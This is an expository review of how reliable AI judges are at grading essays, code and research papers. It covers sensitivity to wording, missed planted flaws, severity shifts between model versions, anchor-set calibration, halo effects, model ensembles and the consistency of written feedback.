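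It is less clear that scores stayed stable when the reading level changed. The average score rose almost steadily with the level, by a third of a point from the simplest version to the most complex. Some of that rise may be due to lost content, because the simplest versions averaged 42 words and the originals 54. Walsh and Ivan's effect sizes divide the average change by the spread of the scores, so they can't show whether the scores of individual responses rose and fell while the average stayed the same.

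Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 72B, on short answers to school science questions. They altered the answers automatically and measured how often the model still agreed with the human grade. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. Typos, scanning errors and filler words lowered agreement somewhat, and swapping in synonyms lowered it most. When Deng and colleagues looked at failures, they found that some of the synonyms had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. In science, "mass" and "weight" mean different things, so a model may be right to mark an answer wrong when one replaces the other. Telling the model's errors from the tester's therefore requires checking each edit.

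Code allows a cleaner test because two programs can look different and behave identically. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, gave AI judges versions of programs that differed only in features such as variable names, comments and formatting, in five programming languages. Every judge they tried scored some versions too high and others too low. Telling the judge to write test cases before scoring did not eliminate these errors. Programming tools can avoid much of this problem by running the student's code against real tests and using the model only to comment on style.

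Confident wording had the clearest effect on peer review. Vasu and colleagues sent a confident and a hesitant rewrite of each submission to six AI reviewers, and all six favoured the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher on 40% of the papers and lower on 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers and only the hesitant version of 2.8%. Targeted edits showed that hedging was the main cause. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three models tested.

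Whether this is a bias depends on whether hedging counts as part of a claim's content. Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the evidence and scope of each claim unchanged, but their hesitant versions hedged far more than the originals, and a claim that "may" hold is weaker than one that holds. The finding is worrying for student essays either way, because teachers ask students to hedge claims that the evidence only partly supports, and a student who learned from such a judge would learn not to.

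### When a planted flaw leaves the score alone

The results are worse when the changes should lower the score. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o damage copies of 508 accepted conference papers in one of three ways: exaggerating the paper's novelty, removing essential details of the method, or adding typos and disorder. When GPT-4o reviewed the damaged copies, the average overall rating fell by no more than 0.07 on the ten-point scale. Removing details of the method didn't significantly lower the score for soundness, but it did lower the score for presentation. A student who received that feedback would improve the writing without restoring the missing details.

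Dycke and Gurevych compared damaging edits with harmless ones. They made 391 flawed copies of 133 papers, for example by changing a result from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion, and 540 copies with neutral changes such as British spelling. Twelve automatic reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed all the copies. The flaws did not change any reviewer's score, share of positive comments or number of comments on soundness significantly more than the neutral edits did.

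Their summary statistic can be used with any judge. It is the absolute difference between the average score change after damaging edits and the average change after neutral edits, divided by the standard deviation of the neutral changes. If neutral edits change an essay's mark by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and planted flaws lower it by an average of 6, the statistic is 2. The best automatic reviewer reached 0.13. To confirm that the method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and this reviewer reached 1.7. Testers who find no effect should include a control like this.

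Newer models detect far more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten papers. According to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while reviewers built on open-weight models missed nearly all planted errors, including blatant ones.

A model can notice an error and barely lower its score. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), three Claude models of different sizes reviewed 60 papers with and without five wrong numbers. The models quoted the wrong numbers in their reviews but lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Deleting the five numbers lowered scores slightly less than getting them wrong. With every table and all the experiments removed, Opus, the largest model, took off about 6 points, Sonnet about 2.5, and Haiku none.

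A score can stay the same after a real flaw is added for several reasons, and the judge's comment helps to tell them apart. If the comment doesn't mention the flaw, the judge probably missed it. If it does, the judge may be giving the flaw too little weight, or the flaw may be too small to matter on that scale. To check whether it is too small, human markers can score both versions without knowing which is which. If they also give both the same mark, the edit was too weak for the test, though this is unlikely when the edit removes all of a paper's experiments.

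Compressed scores can also hide a judge's reaction to a flaw. The models tested by Corsi and colleagues shrank the gaps between assignments. If a judge shrinks the penalty for a flaw by the same proportion, it would deduct only about 1.5 marks where a human would deduct 5, and the noise in a single run could easily mask a deduction that small.

In each of these cases the score is a poor guide to revision. A student who keeps only the changes that raise the mark has little reason to fix an error that the comment points out.

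### Rewording the instructions

The student's work is only half of what the judge receives. The instructions can change too, and Corsi and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on how much they matter. To compare prompts, they set aside 153 of their 761 assignments, which came from 50 psychology modules. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked these at temperature 0 with 27 different prompts, which combined three choices:

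- **The criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- **Help with the scale:** none, the share of students who usually get each grade, or those shares plus a warning that language models bunch marks together.
- **The method:** give a mark directly, assess each criterion first, or choose the degree class first and then a mark within it.

They measured calibration error as the typical (root-mean-square) gap from the human mark.

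| Model | Error across the 27 prompts (marks) | Prompt with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6–11.9 | No rubric, usual grade shares, criterion by criterion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5–11.7 | No rubric, usual grade shares, degree class first |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8–9.5 | Summary of boundaries, grade shares plus warning, criterion by criterion |

The full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to the other two models. Telling the models the usual share of each grade reduced the error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT. The warning about bunching did not improve any model's marking, and it further lowered Claude's and GPT's marks, which were already too low.

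No prompt was best everywhere. Gemini did best without a rubric overall, but at Cambridge its best prompt included the full rubric. The ranking of the 27 prompts at one university barely predicted the ranking at another. Some of this variation is probably chance, because Cambridge contributed only 27 complete assignments to the comparison. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, reports that at each university the worst combination of model and prompt had a larger error than giving every essay the class average. At one university, the error was 10.9 marks for the worst combination, 7.0 for the class average and 5.8 for the best. Picking the extremes from so many combinations exaggerates the gap between best and worst, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge.

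Adding a rubric changes the substance of the request, so this experiment tests more than consistency under rewording. The error figures also don't show how far individual marks moved. GPT's error barely changed from prompt to prompt, but two prompts with the same error could give one essay 58 and 66 if the human mark was 62.

A builder can close both gaps with little extra work. After choosing a prompt on locally marked work, the builder writes five or ten versions with the same meaning, scores the same works with each, and applies the noise subtraction to the individual marks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges of code, likewise recommends reporting sensitivity to such changes alongside accuracy.

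### Changing the form of the answer

A judge's result can also change with the form of answer the prompt requests. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o combine several reviews of a paper into an overall score, then replaced one favourable recommendation with a strong rejection. The overall score fell by 1.65 points when the prompt requested only that score, by 0.58 when the prompt also required brief justifications, and by 0.01 when the prompt required a separate score for each aspect of the paper.

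The same can happen with ratings and yes/no verdicts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked to choose between similar and not similar. The contradiction is mild because 3 is a middling rating, but a tool that treated 3 as a pass would have given opposite results for the two questions.

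Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause of the inconsistency inside five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that called for opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer accounted for nearly all of the difference. They then traced the same judgments in yes/no form. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, were used for both forms, while others, close to the output, were used for only one. They propose that the shared components compute a judgment on a continuous scale and the specialised ones convert it into a number or a word, in which case the inconsistency would come mainly from the conversion.

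To test this, Feldhus and colleagues copied the activity of the shared components from a prompt that produced a five-star rating into a yes/no prompt that would have produced "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer flipped to the positive one at least 99% of the time on three of the tasks. The other models were much less consistent, and on a task with three possible labels their answers flipped less than 5% of the time. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to a conversion stage that spreads probability over competing labels, though they acknowledge that the shared components may depend on the format. So the mechanism is well supported in one small model and plausible in the rest. None of the tasks involved marking student essays.

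An invented example shows how converting probabilities into a single mark can exaggerate a small change. Suppose a model gives the mark 3 a probability of 0.45, 4 a probability of 0.40 and 5 a probability of 0.15. At temperature 0 the student gets a 3. If a trivial edit shifts the first two probabilities to 0.42 and 0.43, the student gets a 4, although the average weighted by probability has moved only from 3.70 to 3.73. Where a provider reveals the probabilities, a builder can report this average and avoid most of the jump. Otherwise, the builder should at least test in the answer format that students will see, because a model that is consistent with yes/no verdicts may not be consistent on a 100-point scale.

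### Who the writer appears to be

Wording also carries clues about the writer. According to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o could often infer a student's background from an essay alone. When it committed to an answer, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about whether English was the student's first language 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Corsi and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, also list race among the characteristics that models can infer and that scores vary with.

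*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) covers essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Among writers in the same official proficiency band, an open-weight model gave higher scores to native speakers of European languages than to native speakers of East Asian ones, and this gap appeared in all three bands. In the lowest band, the model agreed with the official band for 66% of the East Asian essays and only 48% of the European ones. But 164 of the 166 errors on the European essays moved the writer up a band, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the model treated the European writers worse.

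A comparison like this can't prove bias, because each band is broad and the European writers may have been slightly better within it. Comparing reworded versions of the same text avoids this problem. When Vasu and colleagues rewrote papers in styles typical of native and non-native academic English, none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. To check that the test could detect one, they told three of the reviewers to give weight to style, and those three showed a strong preference for the native version.

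Their non-native versions were still grammatical and polished, however, and the work was professional research. Learners' essays contain errors, unusual word choices and unfamiliar ways of organising an argument, any of which might lower a score. Deleting names does not remove these clues. A tester should therefore compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each group of writers, checking whether the judge scores too high or too low, and by how much. If there is a gap, the tester can correct only the language in some of the essays and see how much of the gap remains.

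## Comparing scores across models and model versions

In the audit by Sunkavalli, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a student gets 640 out of 1,000 for a practice essay from a tool that runs on Sonnet 4.5, then makes revisions that would raise that model's score by 40 points. If the company behind the tool switches to Sonnet 4.6 before the student submits the second draft, the new score would be about 547, and the student might conclude that the revision made the essay worse.

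The tool could easily have prevented this by keeping the first draft and scoring both drafts with the new version, whose severity would then affect both scores about equally. Run-to-run noise would remain, so it would still take about ten runs of each draft to show a gain of 40 points. Rescoring doesn't help when a score has to be interpreted on its own, for example against a pass mark or in a chart of a class's progress over a year.

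### How far judges differ in severity

All five version changes in the audit shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

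A builder can't assume that newer models are stricter, since two of the five became more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this on machine-learning research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* and also found shifts in both directions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

Sunkavalli reached all the models through one Amazon platform, so some of the shifts may come from the software that serves the models rather than the models themselves, though a student's score changes either way. The platform also closed Sonnet 4 to accounts like Sunkavalli's after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Sunkavalli found out when Sonnet 4 returned no scores for a fixed set of twelve essays that every judge had to rescore at intervals.

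The differences between models were even larger. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. A builder choosing the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored 147 points below the reference.

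Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On each of the four sets of English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range or less, while those of the most and least severe AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of humans exaggerates the contrast, but on a like-for-like measure the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

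The human reference scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, so they may be too generous or too harsh. That would affect the estimate of how far each judge is from the right score, but not the 219-point gap between judges.

A judge's severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English essays below the human raters by an average of 19% of the score range. On the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. Severity figures from other studies are therefore a poor guide, and a builder has to measure severity with the tool's own task and rubric.

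### Why correlation cannot show severity

The table gives invented scores for four essays from a human and two AI judges. Judge B always scores 200 points below judge A.

| Essay | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 620 | 420 |
| 2 | 600 | 560 | 360 |
| 3 | 700 | 720 | 520 |
| 4 | 800 | 660 | 460 |
| Average | 650 | 640 | 440 |
| Correlation with human | | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The first step in calculating a correlation is to subtract each marker's average from that marker's scores. This leaves −20, −80, 80 and 20 for both judge A and judge B, and −150, −50, 50 and 150 for the human. Multiplying each judge's numbers by the human's and adding the products gives 14,000. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares (13,600 for the judge and 50,000 for the human) gives 0.54. Both judges have the same correlation with the human because subtracting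 the averages removes differences in severity. But with a pass mark of 600, judge A passes three of the essays and judge B fails all four.

Many published results don't show how severe the AI judge is compared with the human. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies, 22 of which reported a correlation, which doesn't reflect severity, but no QWK. QWK does reflect severity, but it also falls when the judge ranks the essays differently from the human, and it doesn't show whether the judge is harsh or lenient. A tester should always report the average gap between the judge's scores and the human's, because it is easy to calculate and shows severity directly.

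### Pinning the version and building an anchor set

The first precaution is to pin the version by requesting a dated model version instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. The tool should also store the version with every score. Pinning only postpones the problem, because providers retire old versions, as happened with Sonnet 4. Before the old version is retired, the builder should prepare a way to convert its scores to the new version's scale.

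Scores can be compared across models and versions using an anchor set, a fixed set of works with trusted human scores. The tool's builder has the judge rescore these works whenever the judge may have changed. The works should come from the tool's own assignments, cover the whole range of quality and ideally have scores from two trained markers. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 works for a judge that is functioning normally.

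The anchors must resemble the work students submit. Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors included some proposals chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. On these anchors, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations, but on 220 ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. For GPT-5.5, the anchors underestimated the shift, giving 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the ordinary proposals.

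### Rescoring the anchors on a schedule

Suppose the builder scored 20 anchor essays in January and scores them again in March. Because the essays are the same, any change beyond ordinary noise comes from the judge. The builder uses a paired t-test to check whether the average change per essay is too large to be chance. With 20 essays, each scored three times by both versions, Sunkavalli's test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time.

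A test on 20 anchor essays often missed the 19-point change between the two Opus versions, which took about 100 essays to detect reliably. If the changes for individual essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 50/√20, or 11 points. A 19-point shift is then only 1.7 standard errors, below the roughly 2.1 needed for statistical significance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points and the same shift is almost four standard errors. The builder should therefore decide how large a shift would matter to students and use enough anchor essays to detect it.

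Checking scores for changes more often makes a false alarm more likely. With a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly checks have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common industry practice of repeating such a test on recent scores every time a new score arrives. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

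Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1. After each anchor is rescored, the stake grows if the gap between the judge's score and the human score has moved in the direction of the bet, and shrinks otherwise. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it. A simpler but less sensitive option is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of planned checks, which allows about 0.4% per check if there are twelve.

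Anchors also help explain a fall in a whole class's scores. If the anchors' scores have fallen too, the judge has changed, but if they are steady, the students' work or the assignment has changed. Li tested this method on chatbot answers and summaries. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs.

A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, because it lowered the live scores so sharply that it could set off the alarm for falling quality before the anchors showed that the prompt was the cause. Li's rule therefore waits for another 300 items before concluding that the work has got worse, and it gave the right answer in 110 of 120 runs. A school that checks student scores daily but anchors only once a term could easily blame its students for a change in the judge.

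### Applying an offset

Once the anchors show how severe a judge is, the builder can correct its scores. The simplest way is to add an offset to every score, equal to the human average on the anchors minus the judge's average. Each judge version needs its own offset. Without these offsets, a class that Sonnet 4.5 scored in spring and Sonnet 4.6 scored in autumn would appear to have declined by 133 points. Offsets calculated from 100 anchors per version removed this apparent decline on average, though a single set of 100 anchors usually left an error of at most 13 points.

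Most of the benefit comes from the first 10 anchors. Averaged over the judges in the audit, the typical error against the human reference was 191 points with no correction, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

The error that remains matters most at a pass mark. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 to the scores of Nova Lite, which was 148 points too harsh on average. These are shares of all the essays:

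| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Offset from 100 anchors | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The four invented essays show why wrongful passes rise. Judge B scores 210 points too low on average, so the offset raises its scores to 630, 570, 730 and 670. Before the correction, judge B wrongly failed essays 2, 3 and 4. Now it wrongly fails only essay 2, but it also wrongly passes essay 1, which the human scored at 500. The offset corrects the average, but the judge still disagrees with the human about which essays are better. A tool that decides who passes should not wrongly pass or fail a quarter of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unaided.

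### Why an offset does not remove compression

An offset shifts every score by the same amount, but when a judge compresses its marks, the error depends on how good the essay is. The second column of the table gives the average error of the models Corsi and colleagues tested at each level of human mark, and the third shows what that error would be if a builder added three marks to every score.

| Human mark | Average error | Error after adding 3 |
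|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 | +14.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 | +5.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 | −8.9 |

Adding a fixed offset to every score helps stronger students but increases the error for the weakest. Adding 3.9 marks to Claude's scores still cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7, because Claude was harsh overall as well as marking within too narrow a range. Gemini was only slightly harsh, and an offset did not reliably improve its marks.

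Corsi and colleagues also stretched the model marks away from their average until they were as spread out as the human marks, which took a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 depending on the university. Stretching magnifies errors along with real differences. If the average is 61 and the model gives 64 to an essay that deserves 60, doubling the distance from the average raises the mark to 67 and the error from 4 marks to 7. For Claude, QWK rose from 0.46 with the offset alone to 0.49, but the average error went back up to 7.6 marks. Choosing by QWK alone would therefore favour the version whose marks are further from the human marks on average.

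Compression may be less severe than these figures suggest. Essays with very high human marks include some that the marker happened to overrate, and a perfect judge would score those lower. Sunkavalli tested for this on the English essays by using one human rater to sort them by quality and the other to measure the judges' errors. Every judge still showed compression on two of the four sets, but there was none on a third, and the pattern was reversed on a set of long stories. Corsi and colleagues had only one mark per assignment, so they couldn't run this check, and some of their 11-mark errors at the extremes probably come from the human marks.

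A correction that varies with the score could undo compression, but it needs more data. In Sunkavalli's audit, matching the judge's whole score distribution to the human one with 100 anchors left a larger typical error (178 points) than a plain offset did (160). Sending only the very strong and very weak essays to a human marker is also hard, because a judge that compresses scores gives them ordinary marks.

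### When a new version needs more than an offset

Some version changes alter more than severity. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each of which calls for a different response.

If only the severity has changed, as was mostly the case with Qwen 3.6, an offset calculated from the anchors is a reasonable fix. If the new version ranks the works differently, no conversion of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, and the builder has to rescore the old work. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. The average barely moved, so an offset would have left the scores almost unchanged.

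The new version may also barely distinguish between works. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific comment on each one, so a builder who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in Mistral Small 3.2's scores but had no effect on the previous version, so a builder should repeat the rewording tests after every update.

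Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on the anchors. First, if more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound works from flawed ones, the builder shouldn't use the new version. Next, if the two versions agree with each other on the ranking less well than each agrees with itself when rerun, old work needs rescoring. If the ranking holds but the versions disagree about more than 10% of the works at the pass mark, an offset or similar correction is enough. Zhang and Yang set these limits by convention after seeing some of their data. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit correctly identified the need for a correction, which cut disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19%.

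### Averaging several models

Universities often have two people mark an essay because their mistakes partly cancel out. Averaging the scores of several models should work the same way, as long as the models make different mistakes.

Corsi and colleagues found that GPT, Claude and Gemini mostly make the same errors. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The weighted average of the three models did not reliably beat the best single model at any of the universities. Agreement between the models was also a poor sign that they were right, since it was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least well.

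Some of this overlap may come from the human markers. If a marker gave an essay 10 marks too few, three accurate models would all appear to mark it too high. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar overlap on tasks where this is much less likely, because 100 people labelled each item. Nine models from seven companies judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

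Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6. In the university study, the three models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 after allowing for the human mark. Using 0.76 in the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent markers.

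The dependability figures from Sunkavalli's audit can't reveal errors that the models share. If all twelve judges overrate an essay, the analysis counts the excess as part of the essay's quality, so a group of models can look highly dependable even when they are all wrong in the same way.

The best model differed from one university to another, but the average of the models' scores came close to the best at every university. Averaging therefore helps a builder who has no local marks for choosing a model. It also reduces the effect of version changes. If one of three models becomes 133 points harsher, the average falls by 44. That is still enough to mislead a student, so every model in the group needs its own anchor checks.

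Some evidence on essay marking is more encouraging. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonian national exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and always within the human score range. It recommends testing which combination of models works best for each rubric category, which is safer than assuming that three models are better than one.

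### Separate scores that share one impression

Many tools score essays on several criteria, such as argument, evidence and style, so that students can see what to work on. These scores may all reflect one overall impression of the essay, known as the halo effect. A student with strong evidence and poor organisation might then get 4 out of 6 for both and not know which to improve.

The usual accuracy figures can hide halo. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) compared models with trained raters on 140 essays, almost all by Asian learners of English. GPT-4.1's complexity scores correlated with the human complexity scores at 0.85, while its single overall scores correlated with them at 0.93. A tool could therefore report the overall score under every criterion and appear to mark each one accurately. Halo only partly explains the 0.93 correlation, because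 learners who write complex sentences also tend to write more accurately and fluently.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's criterion scores after accounting for the quality of the essay and the severity of the judge. Scoring each of the five competencies in a separate call, so that the model had no access to its other scores, roughly halved the typical correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. The correlation fell for five of the six inexpensive models tested. This method requires five calls per essay instead of one.

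It is still unclear whether AI judges show more halo than human markers. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they do, with an average of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained raters, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the raters English ones, on different criteria. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the raters, they showed less halo. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human figures had risen only because Sunkavalli now analysed the raters together with the judges, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

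A more useful test for a feedback tool is whether it can find each learner's own strengths and weaknesses. Bannò and colleagues put all criterion scores on a common scale and subtracted each learner's average, leaving only the differences between criteria. They then checked whether a model identified the criteria on which human raters had scored the learner unusually low or high. Their measure runs from 0 to 100 and penalises false alarms more than misses. Indiscriminate flagging would score about 12.

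GPT-4.1 scored 34 on weaknesses, compared with 31 for a single human rater, and 32 on strengths, compared with 35 for the human. The average of two human raters beat every model on both. These scores are low for both models and humans, even though Bannò and colleagues asked for each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls therefore don't guarantee a reliable profile of strengths and weaknesses, and a builder should run this test before telling a student which criterion is the weakest.

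## Testing whether the written advice stays the same

An AI judge can give almost the same scores each time and still give different advice. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, had GPT-4o score and comment on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, at least 96% of the scores stayed within one point on a ten-point scale. The comments were much less alike, reaching only about 0.3 on a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, where identical texts get 1.

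Similar wording does not reliably indicate similar advice. "Your thesis is vague" and "State the main claim more precisely" have no words in common but call for the same change, while "Shorten the conclusion" and "Expand the conclusion" differ by only one word and call for opposite changes. The tester therefore has to compare the changes each comment recommends.

### Splitting comments into points

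The tester submits the same work several times in new sessions, as in the repeat test for scores, and splits each comment into single points. Each point records what is wrong, where it is and what to do about it. For the history essay that a chatbot marked 68 and then 61, the points are:

| Run | What is wrong | Where | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vague thesis | Introduction | Sharpen it |
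| 1 | Too few primary sources | Main paragraphs | Cite more |
| 1 | Too long | Conclusion | Shorten it |
| 2 | Undefined key terms | Introduction | Define them |
| 2 | Unanswered counterargument | Main paragraphs | Answer it |
| 2 | Too short | Conclusion | Expand it |

Two points match if they name the same fault in the same place. Here, none of the three points from the first run appears again in the second. Two points contradict each other if the student can't follow both. For example, a student can sharpen the thesis and also define the key terms, but can't both shorten and expand the conclusion.

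A person can do all this by hand for a few dozen comments, and a language model can extract the points from larger sets. Wang and colleagues had a model list every problem in a comment, then label whether each one referred to a specific part of the essay, came with a suggestion and included a correction the student could apply directly. Two people each labelled at least 200 samples to check the method. They mostly agreed with each other, and the model did well against their agreed labels.

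A model can also do the matching. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test set for AI code review, the researchers grouped comments by the section of code they referred to, asked a model whether two comments raised the same concern, and took the majority of five answers. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), another code review test set, a model matched each point to a list of changes that human reviewers had requested. On 100 reviews, the people and models doing the matching agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1). Taking the majority of three answers barely improved agreement. The tester should still match a sample of pairs by hand, because a matcher that is too strict makes the judge look less consistent than it is, and one that is too lax hides real differences.

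### Measuring overlap, priority and contradiction

The main measure is the share of points in one run that recur in another, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose an essay has three serious faults and nine lesser ones, and the judge mentions each serious fault with probability 0.9 and each lesser one with probability 0.25.

- The average list has 3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.25 = 4.95 points.
- Two runs both mention a given fault with probability 0.9² or 0.25², so they share 3 × 0.81 + 9 × 0.0625 = 2.99 points on average.
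- The share that recurs is about 2.99 / 4.95, or 60%.

If a student resubmitted this essay unchanged, about two of the five pieces of advice would change. Over five runs, the student would see about ten of the twelve faults, but fewer than two of them would appear every time. A tester who counted only the points that appeared in all five runs would report 18%, which makes the judge look far less consistent than the average over pairs of runs does. That average is the better figure to publish because it doesn't depend on the number of runs.

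The builder can raise the overlap by showing only the points that appear in at least three of five runs. In the example, the student then sees about four points, and 78% of them would recur if the tool repeated the whole procedure. This takes five calls and a matching step for each comment, and it drops some true points that the judge raises only occasionally.

The second measure is how often two runs give the same top priority. It matters most to a student who has time to fix only one thing. If the tool doesn't rank its points, the tester should ask it to, because the first point in a comment may come first only because it is about the introduction. In the example, if the judge always ranks one of the three serious faults first but chooses among them at random, two runs will agree on the top priority a third of the time.

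The third measure is the share of pairs of runs that contain at least one contradiction. If the feedback is to shorten the conclusion in four runs and to expand it in a fifth, four of the ten possible pairs contradict each other. A student who submits the essay twice has a 40% chance of getting opposite advice, even though only one run in five differs from the others.

### Separating harmless variation from harmful

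Every point in the example is true, so the variation is harmless in that sense. A judge that mentions five of twelve real faults will pick different ones each time, and its choices can vary more when there are more faults. In *SWR-Bench*, the best tool found the needed change 38% of the time when a piece of code needed only one, but found only 9% of the changes when the code needed five or more. Weak work may therefore get the least stable advice.

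Contradictions and invented faults do more damage. To find invented faults, someone has to check each point against the work, preferably without knowing how often it appeared. *SWR-Bench* examines 100 false alarms about how code behaves. In 48, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. In one of these, it warned that a value might have the wrong type although another line in the same change guaranteed the right one. Another 16 were too vague to act on.

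Recurring points also need checking, because a judge can report the same nonexistent fault every time. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five Claude setups each search ten small JavaScript applications for security flaws five times. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never contacted a database. In another, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw and were probably right, although the conventional scanner used for comparison had missed it.

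### The resubmission test

Students rarely resubmit a draft unchanged, so the tester should also submit a version revised to follow the advice. One person makes only the changes that the advice calls for, and a second person checks that each change fixes the fault. The tester then compares the new feedback with the old and marks each original point as closed, partly closed, still open or reversed. A point is reversed if the new feedback recommends undoing the change, such as expanding a conclusion that was shortened on the earlier advice. Some reversals are fair, because the revision may have cut too much, and the second person should decide which these are.

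Points also disappear by chance, so the tester needs several runs of both drafts. In the earlier example, if a serious fault were still there, the chance that five runs would all omit it is 1 in 100,000. For a lesser fault the chance is 24%, so its absence is weak evidence of a fix. The test can therefore show whether the judge recognises a fix only for points that it raised reliably on the first draft.

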